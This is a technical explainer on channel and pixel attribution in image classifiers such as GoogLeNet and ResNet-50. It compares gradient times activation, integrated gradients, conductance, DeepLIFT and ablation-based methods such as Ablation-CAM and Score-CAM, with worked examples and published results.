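Saliency maps often highlight much more of a picture than the class seems to need. Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, identify the use of logits as a main cause. Their remedy works on top of existing attribution methods:

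1. Compute a map for each class in a chosen set.
2. At each pixel, apply a softmax across the classes' values, which gives every class a share of that pixel.
3. Multiply each class's map by its share, and blank out the pixels where the share is less than 0.01 above an equal split.

The first version of the study, *Now you see me!*, tested this on 12,500 images, each made of four ImageNet photographs in a two-by-two grid. The map for a class should fall in the quadrant containing that class, and a map spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

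| Method | Share in the right quadrant, alone | With class competition |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Input times gradient | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients, a path method | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The average gain was 0.24, but it was roughly half that on a vision transformer. The February 2026 revision extends the tests to 18 attribution methods and 7 architectures, with improvements of up to a factor of two.

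The grid test suits the method because the comparison set consisted of the four classes in the grid. On ordinary photographs from COCO, the average gain on ResNet-50 was only 0.04. Walter and colleagues also blurred images and restored the highest-scoring pixels first, to see how quickly the classification recovered. Scores for ResNet-50 rose by 0.01 or 0.02, while those for the vision transformer stayed the same or fell by up to 0.08. Walter and colleagues suggest that maps highlighting the whole object score better on this test, whereas theirs highlight details such as the handle of a mug.

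The same reasoning applies to channels, because evidence shared equally by all classes cancels in the softmax however it is grouped. The study's numbers do not apply, because it scored pixels in grids that keep the classes in separate places, whereas a fur channel fires on both the dog and the cat. Channels also have no known right answer comparable to the known quadrant in the grids. Contributions add up to the target under plain subtraction, but not under the softmax or the blanking.

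Walter and colleagues point out that subtraction removes features that two classes share, even when the network relies on them for both, so it makes sense to show the dog logit and the difference side by side. A channel that scores high on the logit but near zero on the difference, like A, is evidence for both classes. As a quick check for saliency maps, *CASE* (2025) suggests scoring the same image for two classes and counting how many of the top features overlap. This works equally well for channels. If the top ten channels for "dog" and "cat" are nearly the same, neither list explains why the network chose "dog" over "cat".

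### Early, middle and late layers

The layers of GoogLeNet illustrate the trade-offs.

| Layer | What its channels tend to detect | Channels and grid | What lies between it and the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| inception3a | edges and textures | 256 on 28 by 28 | eight modules, an average and a linear layer |
| inception4d | object parts, such as ears and snouts | 528 on 14 by 14 | three modules, an average and a linear layer |
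| inception5b | larger parts and whole objects | 1,024 on 7 by 7 | an average and a linear layer |

An early layer has the finest grid and can expose reliance on a simple texture before later layers merge it with other features. But an edge detector serves nearly every class, so its score is hard to interpret, and a linear estimate has to approximate the effect of many ReLUs and pooling steps. Woerl (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that gradient noise grows with depth, and that Grad-CAM maps are less affected by it at the top layer than at intermediate ones. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports, from experience rather than measurement, that attribution is more consistent to high-level features near the output than to the input.

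Saliency maps usually use the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between meaning and location. Channel scores are summed over positions, so the layer's coarse grid matters less for them, and in GoogLeNet the division of the output among channels is exact at this layer. However, explanations here can be nearly circular, such as finding that a dog-face detector supported "dog". An earlier layer such as inception4d can reveal more about how the network reached that answer, for example that the ears contributed more than the snout. A sensible approach is to start at the last layer, where the arithmetic is reliable, and then use earlier layers to break its main channels into parts.

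Scores from different layers should not be added together. An ear channel in inception4d may feed a dog-face channel in inception5b, and adding their scores would count the same evidence twice.

### Where to read the activations

Gradient times activation gives the same result whether it is computed just before or just after a ReLU. If the neuron is on, its value and gradient are the same on both sides. If it is off, the product is zero on both sides, because the gradient is zero before the ReLU and the activation is zero after it.

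Methods that use gradients on their own depend on whether the layer is read before or after the ReLU. The ear channel in the worked example had gradients of 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 after the ReLU but fired only at the first two positions. Before the ReLU, assuming negative values at the other two positions, the gradients would be 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and Grad-CAM's weight would fall from 0.35 to 0.25. Reading after the ReLU is usually clearer, because zero then means the detector did not fire. The choice also matters when a method compares activations with a baseline other than zero, or when ablation replaces them with their mean.

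In residual networks such as ResNet-50, the layers inside a block produce only part of each channel's output. A residual block computes x + f(x), where a few convolutional layers calculate the correction f(x) and a direct connection carries the input x around them. Suppose a channel enters a block with activation 5, the correction is −1 and the block outputs 4. If the gradient at the block's output is 1, the channel contributes 4 to the class score, but using the correction alone gives −1 because it leaves out the 5 carried by the direct connection.

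Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) state in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that the chosen neurons must be both necessary and sufficient to compute the target. The output of a whole residual block, after the addition and the ReLU, is sufficient. Scores for a layer inside the block describe only what that layer added, because the layer is not sufficient by itself. A single one of GoogLeNet's parallel filter banks is also insufficient. In inception4d, for example, 288 channels cover 3 by 3 patches, but a full account needs all 528 channels in the layer.

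### Keeping positive and negative evidence apart

A channel's net score estimates the effect of silencing it, but separate positive and negative totals are better for finding out how the channel was used, especially below the last layer. If c(p,k) is the contribution of channel k at position p, the two totals are

C⁺_k = Σ_p max(0, c(p,k)) and C⁻_k = Σ_p min(0, c(p,k)).

The split has to come before the sum over positions, because summing first would cancel contributions such as fur's 2 and −2 in the worked example, leaving nothing to split.

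A contrastive target requires subtracting one class's contributions from the other's at each position, before splitting the results into positive and negative totals. Suppose a channel adds 3 to "dog" and 1 to "cat" at one position, and 2 to "dog" and 3 to "cat" at another. The differences are 2 and −1, so the channel favoured "dog" at the first position and "cat" at the second. Splitting each class's contributions first would give positive totals of 5 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", and negative totals of zero. Subtracting those totals would leave a single score of 1, which doesn't show that the channel favoured "cat" at the second position.

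When only an average and a linear layer follow the last layer, a channel's contributions at that layer all have the same sign, so the split is unnecessary. This holds even when the target is the difference between two classes.

Splitting by position cannot separate effects that cancel within a single neuron. An ear neuron might feed both a dog detector that raises the target and a cat detector that lowers it, and the ear neuron's gradient is the sum of the two effects. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's DeepLIFT method can track positive and negative contributions separately at each neuron as it works backward through the network, so inputs whose effects cancel there can still receive credit.

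## Adding up gradients along a path from a baseline

Gradient times activation assumes that the target's slope stays constant between the photograph's activations and zero. Two small examples adapted from *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) show how this assumption can fail.

Suppose a neuron computes y = 2x and the output is z = min(y, 1). As x rises from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 2. The output rises with y until both reach 1, then stays flat. At y = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times activation gives the neuron a score of 0, even though it raised the output by 1. This problem is called saturation. It occurs in ReLU networks when one detector switches off another, since min(y, 1) equals 1 − ReLU(1 − y). For example, once an ear detector has switched off a teapot detector, a slightly stronger ear activation doesn't change the teapot detector's output,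 so the gradient misses the ear detector's effect in switching it off.

The estimate can also overshoot. For example, if the output is max(y − 1, 0) and y is 1.1, the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1. Gradient times activation then gives 1.1, eleven times the output, because it includes the increase in y from 0 to 1, which has no effect on the output.

Multiplying the slope by each small change in y and adding up the results along the whole path removes both errors. In the first example, the slope is 1 until y reaches 1 and 0 afterwards, so the total is 1. In the second, the slope is 0 until y reaches 1 and then 1, so the total is 0.1.

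### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this idea into a method for scoring pixels, called integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of whatever the picture contains. For image networks they used a black image. The method blends the baseline x′ into the photograph x along a straight line,

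x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1.

With a black baseline, this amounts to turning up the brightness of the photograph. The score of pixel value i is its total change multiplied by its average gradient along the line:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂T/∂x_i dα,

where T is the target and the gradient is the one at x(α).

Channel attribution requires applying the same method to a hidden layer, which researchers have done in three main ways. Let y_j be the activation of neuron j in that layer, Y all of the layer's activations, and F the part of the network that turns Y into the target. A prime marks a baseline value.

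**Integrated gradients on the layer** treats the hidden activations as if they were the input. They move in a straight line from Y′ to Y, and the score is

(y_j − y′_j) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y_j dα, with the gradient taken at Y′ + α(Y − Y′).

**Internal influence** is an average gradient. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, defined it over any chosen distribution of images, such as one photograph or all photographs of cats. If the distribution is the straight line from the baseline to the photograph, the score is

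∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y_j dα, with the gradient taken at the activations that x(α) produces.

**Conductance** is the share of the pixels' integrated gradients that passes through a neuron. Dhamdhere and colleagues obtained it by splitting each pixel's gradient with the chain rule:

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y_j)(∂y_j/∂x_i) dα.

In all three cases, a channel's score is the sum over its neurons.

### Conductance as a path through the hidden layer

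The formula for conductance uses the derivative of every neuron with respect to every pixel value. GoogLeNet's input has 150,528 pixel values and inception4d has 103,488 neurons, so there are more than 15 billion of these derivatives at each step along the line. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly, so they limited one of their tests to 100 images.

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in their 2018 paper on neuron importance that most of this work is unnecessary. Their derivation has three steps:

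1. Each pixel value moves at a constant rate along the line, so x_i − x′_i equals dx_i/dα and can replace it inside the integral.
2. Moving the sum over pixels inside the integral gives ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y_j) [Σ_i (∂y_j/∂x_i)(dx_i/dα)] dα.
3. By the chain rule, the expression in square brackets is dy_j/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the picture brightens.

Conductance is therefore

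Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y_j)(dy_j/dα) dα.

The pixels have dropped out. What remains is an integral along a path in the hidden layer, namely the curve that the activations trace while the image moves in a straight line. Shrikumar and colleagues called this form neuron integrated gradients. It can be computed as follows:

1. Make n + 1 evenly spaced images, numbered from 0 (the baseline) to n (the photograph).
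2. Run the network on each image and record the layer's activations.
3. For images 1 to n, compute the gradient of the target with respect to these activations.
4. For each neuron, multiply its gradient at image i by the change in its activation since image i − 1, and add up the products.

In symbols, where g_j(i) is the gradient at image i, the sum is

Cond_j ≈ Σ_{i=1..n} g_j(i) · [y_j(i) − y_j(i−1)].

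With a single step, this method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the activation and its baseline value. If all the neurons are off at the baseline, the result is gradient times activation.

The names can be confusing. Captum, a widely used attribution library for the PyTorch framework, implements this method as LayerConductance, according to its *Layer Attribution* page. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page describes a different function, NeuronIntegratedGradients, which attributes one neuron's own activation to the pixels.

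Conductance also links channel scores to pixel saliency maps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines the part of pixel i's score that flows through neuron j. Summing these parts over neurons gives the pixel's integrated gradient, and summing them over pixels gives the neuron's conductance. The pixel map and the channel scores therefore divide the same total, as HiResCAM and gradient times activation do within a single layer.

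### Completeness and why it holds

Completeness means that a layer's contributions add up to the target's change from the baseline, F(Y) − F(Y′). According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning. Without it, scores can rank channels, but a score of 2 doesn't measure an amount of change in the target.

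The proof covers any path through the layer from Y′ to Y. By the chain rule, the target changes along the path at the rate

dF/dα = Σ_j (∂F/∂y_j)(dy_j/dα).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives F(Y) − F(Y′) on the left and the sum of the neurons' contributions on the right, so the two are equal. ReLUs have a kink where the gradient is undefined, but a path normally crosses kinks only at isolated points, which don't affect the integral. The proof requires F to depend on the network's input only through this layer, so it fails for a layer inside a residual block.

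Conductance and integrated gradients on the layer are complete because each is an integral of this form. Internal influence lacks the factor dy_j/dα and is not complete. Gradient times activation is complete only in special cases, such as when the target is a linear function of the layer's activations plus a constant.

### One total, several splits

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how that total is divided among the neurons. For example, a layer might have two neurons, y₁ = x and y₂ = x², with the target F = y₁·y₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, both neurons and the target also go from 0 to 1. The gradient of F with respect to each neuron is the other neuron's activation.

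| Method | y₁ | y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Internal influence | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Integrated gradients on the layer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

For conductance, y₁ gets ∫ x² dx = 1/3 and y₂ gets ∫ x · 2x dx = 2/3. The share for y₂ is larger because y₂ rises mostly late, when y₁ is already large and each increase in y₂ adds more to the product. The straight path through the layer doesn't reflect this timing. Both activations equal α throughout, so each neuron gets ∫ α dα = 1/2.

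Both splits are complete. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution as "underdetermined without additional assumptions". Two paths with the same endpoints can divide the same credit differently. The choice of path has no effect where the gradient is constant, as at GoogLeNet's last convolutional layer, but it matters more in lower layers.

Because conductance follows a curved path through the layer's activations, it can give a score to a neuron that is silent in the photograph. Suppose a detector responds only to dim pictures, with activation x(1 − x), where x runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The activation is 0 at both ends of the path. If the target is this activation multiplied by a second neuron equal to x, the silent detector gets ∫ x(1 − 2x) dx = −1/6 and the second neuron gets +1/6. The scores add up to zero, which is the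 target's total change. Integrated gradients on the layer gives the silent detector zero because its activation is the same at both ends. A list of channels ranked by conductance could include the silent detector and confuse readers who look for it in the photograph, so it helps to check that a channel with high conductance also fires on the photograph.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried to settle the choice of path with axioms, properties that any good method should have. They argued that only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms that includes completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. They also acknowledged an alternative that averages over many paths. For min(x₁, x₂), as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, which sets the minimum, while the alternative gives each input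 half. They called the preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

Lundstrom and colleagues later showed that the claim about path methods is false as stated. Its proof came from work in economics on sharing a project's cost, where the cost never falls as demand grows, but a network's output can fall as its inputs grow. The result does hold for a broad class of networks with an added axiom that no input gets a negative score if the target never falls as the inputs move from the baseline to their actual values. Conductance can break this axiom in the hidden layer, as the −1/6 above shows.

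Leino and colleagues reject completeness as a requirement. They distinguish attribution, which divides up an amount, from influence, which measures how sensitive the output is to a neuron, and they see no reason for sensitivities to add up to a particular total. They derive the average gradient from their own axioms. One is that a linear model's coefficients are its influences. Another is that influence should depend only on how the network behaves on the chosen distribution, because its behaviour far from real data is unpredictable.

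Internal influence and conductance disagree most clearly when a neuron computes y = −x and the output is simply y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. Internal influence gives the neuron +1, which Dhamdhere and colleagues call the wrong sign, while conductance gives −1. Internal influence is positive because the output rises whenever y rises, but conductance also accounts for the fact that y fell. Conductance is better suited to channel attribution, which is meant to explain what happened for one photograph.

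### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, so that the contributions add up to roughly the score itself. This advice suits probabilities, but a logit of zero has no special meaning. For a logit target, the contributions add up only to the difference between the input's logit and the baseline's.

With a black baseline, black pixels in a photograph get no credit because the factor x_i − x′_i is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird's black feathers. For channels, the problem is that a black image does not switch off every detector, because convolutions add constants and some detectors respond to darkness. Suppose a dark-fur detector has an activation of 5 on the black image and 3 on a photograph of a black dog, with a gradient of 1 along the whole path. It contributes (3 − 5) × 1 = −2 relative to the black image,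 but +3 relative to a baseline where the whole layer is off. The −2 correctly reflects that the detector is less active on the photograph than on the black image, but that is probably not what the reader wanted to know.

Setting the whole layer to zero makes the scores easier to interpret, because each activation is then measured from zero. But no real image produces an all-zero layer, and the upper part of the network has never received one as input. Sarpong and Commey list several other baselines. One is the mean ImageNet image, which is close to uniform grey. Another is a blurred copy of the image being explained, which keeps its colours but removes the detail. Averaging the scores over many training images as baselines compares the image with typical ones, and using an image from a rival class compares it with that class.

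The software's default baseline is also worth checking. Captum uses an input of zeros if the user doesn't supply a baseline. For many ImageNet models, preprocessing subtracts the average colour from each pixel, so an input of zeros represents a grey image rather than a black one.

### Choosing the number of steps

Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the amount of computation grows with the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient calls at between 20 and 300, and Captum's default is 50. Melander and colleagues used ten for the channels of ResNet-50, which took about three times as long as a single gradient.

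Completeness can be used to test whether the steps are small enough. In the example with y₁ = x and y₂ = x², Shrikumar and colleagues' sum with n steps is 1 + 1/n instead of 1, so it is 10 per cent too high with ten steps and 2 per cent with fifty. Captum can report this gap for LayerConductance as the convergence delta.

The individual scores can be wrong even when the gap is small. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step is usually more accurate than using only the later one. In the same example, averaging gives a total of exactly 1 with any number of steps, but with only one step it gives each neuron 1/2, although their conductances are 1/3 and 2/3. A better test than the gap is to double the number of steps and see whether the top channels or their scores change.

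### DeepLIFT, a cheaper alternative

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje's DeepLIFT avoids the integral. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the photograph. Its Rescale rule then works backwards through the network, using the average slope of each nonlinear step between the two runs. This gives the same contributions as the integral in both the saturation and overshoot examples. In the saturation example, y went from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 1, so the average slope is 1/2 and the contribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1. In the overshoot example, the average slope is 0.1/1.1 and the contribution is 0.1.

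DeepLIFT's contributions are complete and take only one backward pass to compute. However, two networks that give the same output for every input can get different scores if they compute that output in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a serious fault because chance in training can produce such differences. Sarpong and Commey describe the Rescale rule as an approximation to integrated gradients only for restricted designs. Their conditions exclude networks that concatenate banks of channels, as GoogLeNet does, or have skip connections, as ResNet does. For these networks, they advise treating the Rescale rule as a separate method.

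A second rule, RevealCancel, handles evidence that cancels out. Suppose a later detector computes ReLU(p − q), with p = 2 from an ear and q = 3 from a whisker, and both are 0 at the baseline. The output is 0 at the baseline, on the photograph and everywhere on the straight line between them, so integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both give the ear and the whisker zero. RevealCancel averages the positive input's effect with and without the negative one, and vice versa. The ear raises the output by 2 on its own and by 0 if the whisker is already present, so it gets +1, and the whisker similarly gets −1. The total is still 0, but the scores now reflect that the ear would have raised the output if the whisker had not been there.

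### The GoogLeNet tests

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other ways to score the 5,484 filters in nine of GoogLeNet's layers, using the logit of the top class as the target. For each score and each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten highest-scoring filters, silenced them one at a time and measured how far the logit fell. They also ran a version of the test on 100 inputs to a convolutional network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The correlations between the scores and the falls were as follows.

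| Score | GoogLeNet | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The correlation of 0.07 is strong evidence against ranking channels by how strongly they activate. The figure for internal influence is negative because that measure omits the factor for how far each neuron moved. The numbers that represent words in the review classifier are mostly negative, so omitting this factor often reverses the sign.

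Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute gradient times activation's lead to the design of the test. Silencing one filter while leaving the rest alone is much like taking a large step along that filter's gradient. Similarly, in the example F = y₁·y₂, removing either neuron lowers the target by 1, which is exactly the score gradient times activation gives it, whereas no complete method can give both neurons a score of 1. The 0.92 is still meaningful, because gradient times activation was the best method for estimating what would happen without one particular channel, and it took the least computation. Conductance instead divides up the whole change from the baseline.

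They also silenced filters cumulatively, in decreasing order of conductance, until the network's classification changed. This took 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Silencing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the classification for only 5 images. This test compared conductance only with internal influence, so it doesn't show whether conductance works better than gradient times activation.

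Dhamdhere and colleagues tested all four scores on feature selection. They used four sets of five classes: one of dog breeds, one of boats and ships, and two chosen at random. For each set, they picked the filters with the highest total scores on about 30 training images per class, then trained a simple linear classifier on those filters alone. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The accuracy over all four sets, in per cent, was as follows.

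| Score used to pick filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance clearly led with five filters. With twenty, it was 3.4 points ahead of gradient times activation, a difference of about a dozen images out of roughly 400. The test measures how useful the filters are to a new classifier, which is only indirect evidence of how GoogLeNet used them.

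Leino and colleagues had better results with internal influence on a similar task. They kept only the most influential units in a layer of VGG-16 and used the reduced network to recognise a single class. It found 71 per cent of the chainsaw examples, compared with 14 per cent for the full network and 21 per cent when they chose the units by activation.

### Errors and runtimes on handwritten digits

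Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether the scores could predict the effect of switching off many neurons together. They used a small network that recognises handwritten MNIST digits, with a black image as the baseline. In each convolutional layer, they reset the 10 per cent of neurons whose activations had moved furthest from baseline to their baseline values. They measured the error as the average gap between the predicted and actual change in the target.

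| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |

Using ten times as many steps did not reduce the error, so imprecise integration did not cause it. Completeness guarantees the right total only when every neuron is reset to its baseline, and this test reset only a tenth of them. Four of the five rows are almost identical, which suggests that the gradients changed little along the path in this small network. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that saturation may keep a single gradient from doing as well elsewhere. DeepLIFT with its default rules, which apply RevealCancel in the fully connected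 layers, clearly performed best. The runtimes exaggerate how slow conductance is, since the program handled one image at a time and better batching would have made it faster.

### Newer comparisons

These results date from 2018, and most later comparisons concern other kinds of network. Lundstrom and colleagues silenced neurons in ResNet-152 in order of their average conductance. In an early convolutional layer, silencing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, while silencing the lowest-scoring first preserved it better than a random order did. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference. They compared conductance only with random choice. *Model Specific Task Similarity for Vision Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* and *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (both 2026) used Captum to apply conductance to models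 that process language.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant recent tests in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They call conductance arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks omit it and use similar methods instead. One of these, IG-inputs, averages a neuron's gradient over the blended inputs and multiplies the average by the neuron's total change. For y₁ = x and y₂ = x², this gives 1/3 and 1/2, which do not add up to 1. Another, IG-activations, blends the hidden activations instead of the inputs.

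One benchmark tests how well methods find the parts of the language model Llama 3.1 that produce a given behaviour. Lower scores are better, and random choice scores 0.74. When the methods rated connections between parts, a single gradient did best, averaging 0.08, compared with 0.10 for IG-inputs and 0.16 for IG-activations. When they rated the parts themselves, integrated gradients did slightly better than a single gradient, at 0.41 against 0.45. In tests on individual neurons, RelP beat ten-step integrated gradients in almost all settings with one backward pass. RelP freezes each nonlinear step at its current setting, which makes the network simpler to differentiate, and then multiplies gradient by activation.

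The success of RelP does not offer a better method for GoogLeNet, because in a convolutional network built from ReLUs and max pooling, RelP is the same as gradient times activation and has the same errors from saturation and overshoot. A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, and freezing that multiplier does not change the gradient. The same is true of max pooling if the choice of the largest activation stays fixed.

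## Measuring contribution by removing or keeping channels

Gradient methods estimate how the target would change without a channel, while ablation measures the change by replacing the channel and rerunning the layers above. Channel k's contribution is F(A) − F(A₋ₖ), where F computes the target from the layer's activations, A is the original activations, and A₋ₖ is the same activations with channel k replaced at every position. Ablation does not use the gradient, so it can detect a channel's effect even when the gradient is zero.

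Ablating each channel of inception4d separately takes 528 partial reruns per photograph, while gradient times activation takes one backward pass. Gradient times activation predicted the effect of removing single GoogLeNet filters well, so single removals are mostly useful for checking its scores. Intervening on many channels together gives more information but takes more computation. Searching for a small set of channels that preserves the class score takes thousands of passes, and averaging a channel's effect over many combinations takes tens of thousands.

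### What to put in the channel's place

The replacement value can change even the sign of a score, as the baseline can in integrated gradients. Suppose a fur channel raises the Labrador logit and has an activation of 3 on a photograph of a short-haired dog, but 5 on average over the dataset. Replacing the activation with zero gives a positive score, while replacing it with the mean gives a negative one. The first score measures the effect of the whole fur response, and the second compares this dog with a typical photograph, which has more fur.

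Each replacement can also give the later layers something they don't normally see.

| Replacement | What the later layers receive | How it can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | no response anywhere | some channels, such as one for overall brightness, may never be silent on a real photograph |
| Dataset mean | a weak response | a channel that is usually 0 and occasionally 10 may average 0.5, a value it rarely produces |
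| Baseline image | the channel's map for a black or blurred picture | one channel signals darkness while the rest signal a sunlit dog |
| Another photograph | a real map from a random picture | the map may contain evidence for something else, such as a teapot handle |

*The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of language models, compares ways of replacing activations and favours the one that always uses a naturally occurring set of activations. It also warns that zero is typically outside the range a network has learned to handle. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing activations with their mean deletes only information that varies across the dataset. A channel with the same activation on every photograph would therefore score zero under mean replacement, however much the logit depended on it.

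Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or creates a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that keeps the network's predictions closest to the originals on average. They tested this on the language model GPT-2-small, using sentences that it completes with a person's name. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11 per cent as much loss as zero, 33 per cent as much as the mean and 18 per cent as much as the value from a random example, so most of the apparent importance under those three replacements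 came from spoofing.

Those figures may not apply to image classifiers with ReLUs, where zero is an ordinary value that means the detector did not fire. The one direct comparison on such a network supports using zero. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of channels from an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell further when they substituted means than zeros. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) instead chose the mean in *Neuron Shapley* because it preserves the average signal that reaches the next layer. Zero is a sensible default for a layer read after its ReLU, and a second run with the mean will show which channels' scores depend on the choice.

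### Heatmaps weighted by removal tests

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, used single removals to replace the average gradients of Grad-CAM. The weight of channel k is the fall in the class logit when the channel is set to zero, divided by the original logit:

w_k = (S − S_k)/S.

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the activation maps. Apart from the common factor 1/S, the weights are already channel attributions, but as with Grad-CAM, the published output is a single map that combines them.

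Multiplying Ablation-CAM's weights by the activations counts the activations twice. At GoogLeNet's last layer, removing a channel lowers the logit by the channel's class weight times its average activation, so these weights already include the activations. Suppose two channels have the same class weight and fire in patches of the same size, but one fires twice as strongly. Class activation mapping makes the stronger channel's patch twice as bright, which matches its contribution to the logit, while Ablation-CAM makes it four times as bright.

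*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) masks parts of the image instead of removing channels. It enlarges each channel's activation map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it, which darkens the places where the channel did not fire. It then compares the class score of the masked photograph with that of a baseline image. A softmax over the channels turns the results into channel weights that add up to one.

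The Score-CAM paper motivates its method with a photograph on which Grad-CAM's weights seemed to be in the wrong order. Of three channels, the one with the highest weight, 0.035, raised the class score least when only its region of the photograph was kept. The paper also compares methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs by keeping only the half of each photograph that a method marked as most important. The class score fell by 31.5 per cent on average with Score-CAM and by 47.8 per cent with Grad-CAM. The test suits Score-CAM, which chooses its weights by masking photographs in much the same way.

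Score-CAM's weights measure how much the image regions where a channel fires affect the class score, not how much the channel itself contributes. If an ear detector and a whisker detector fire in the same spatial pattern, their masks are identical and so are their weights, even if one raised the Labrador logit and the other lowered it. The softmax also makes every weight positive, so a weight cannot show that a channel lowered the logit.

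Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM are both slow. *CF-CAM* (2025) reports that Ablation-CAM needs one forward pass per channel plus one for the original image. Score-CAM also needs a pass for every channel. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) reviews faster successors, including Ablation-CAM++, which removes channels in groups, and Cluster-CAM, which groups similar channels to reduce the number of passes.

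### Do class-selective channels matter?

Most removal studies measure accuracy over many photographs, which is a coarser measure than a logit. A removal that lowers the winning logit from 12 to 9 doesn't change accuracy if the runner-up is at 5. But these studies are still relevant to a basic assumption of channel attribution, that individual channels make identifiable contributions.

Morcos and colleagues questioned this assumption. They measured how strongly each unit preferred one class:

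selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A score of 1 means that the unit fires for one class only. They then removed units one at a time. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing selective channels did less harm. In ResNet-50, selective channels were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or making pictures of what excites them, may be misleading. They added that they had tested selectivity for classes and not for features, and an ear detector serves many classes.

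Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides large losses in individual classes. They removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a selective channel lowered overall accuracy slightly less than removing a less selective one, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it lowered accuracy more on the worst-affected class.

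Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, because some classes would lose accuracy by chance with only 200 test photographs each. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations so that each new axis was a random mixture of channels, then removed these mixtures one at a time. The worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they removed real channels, so the channels are more specialised than arbitrary directions in the layer.

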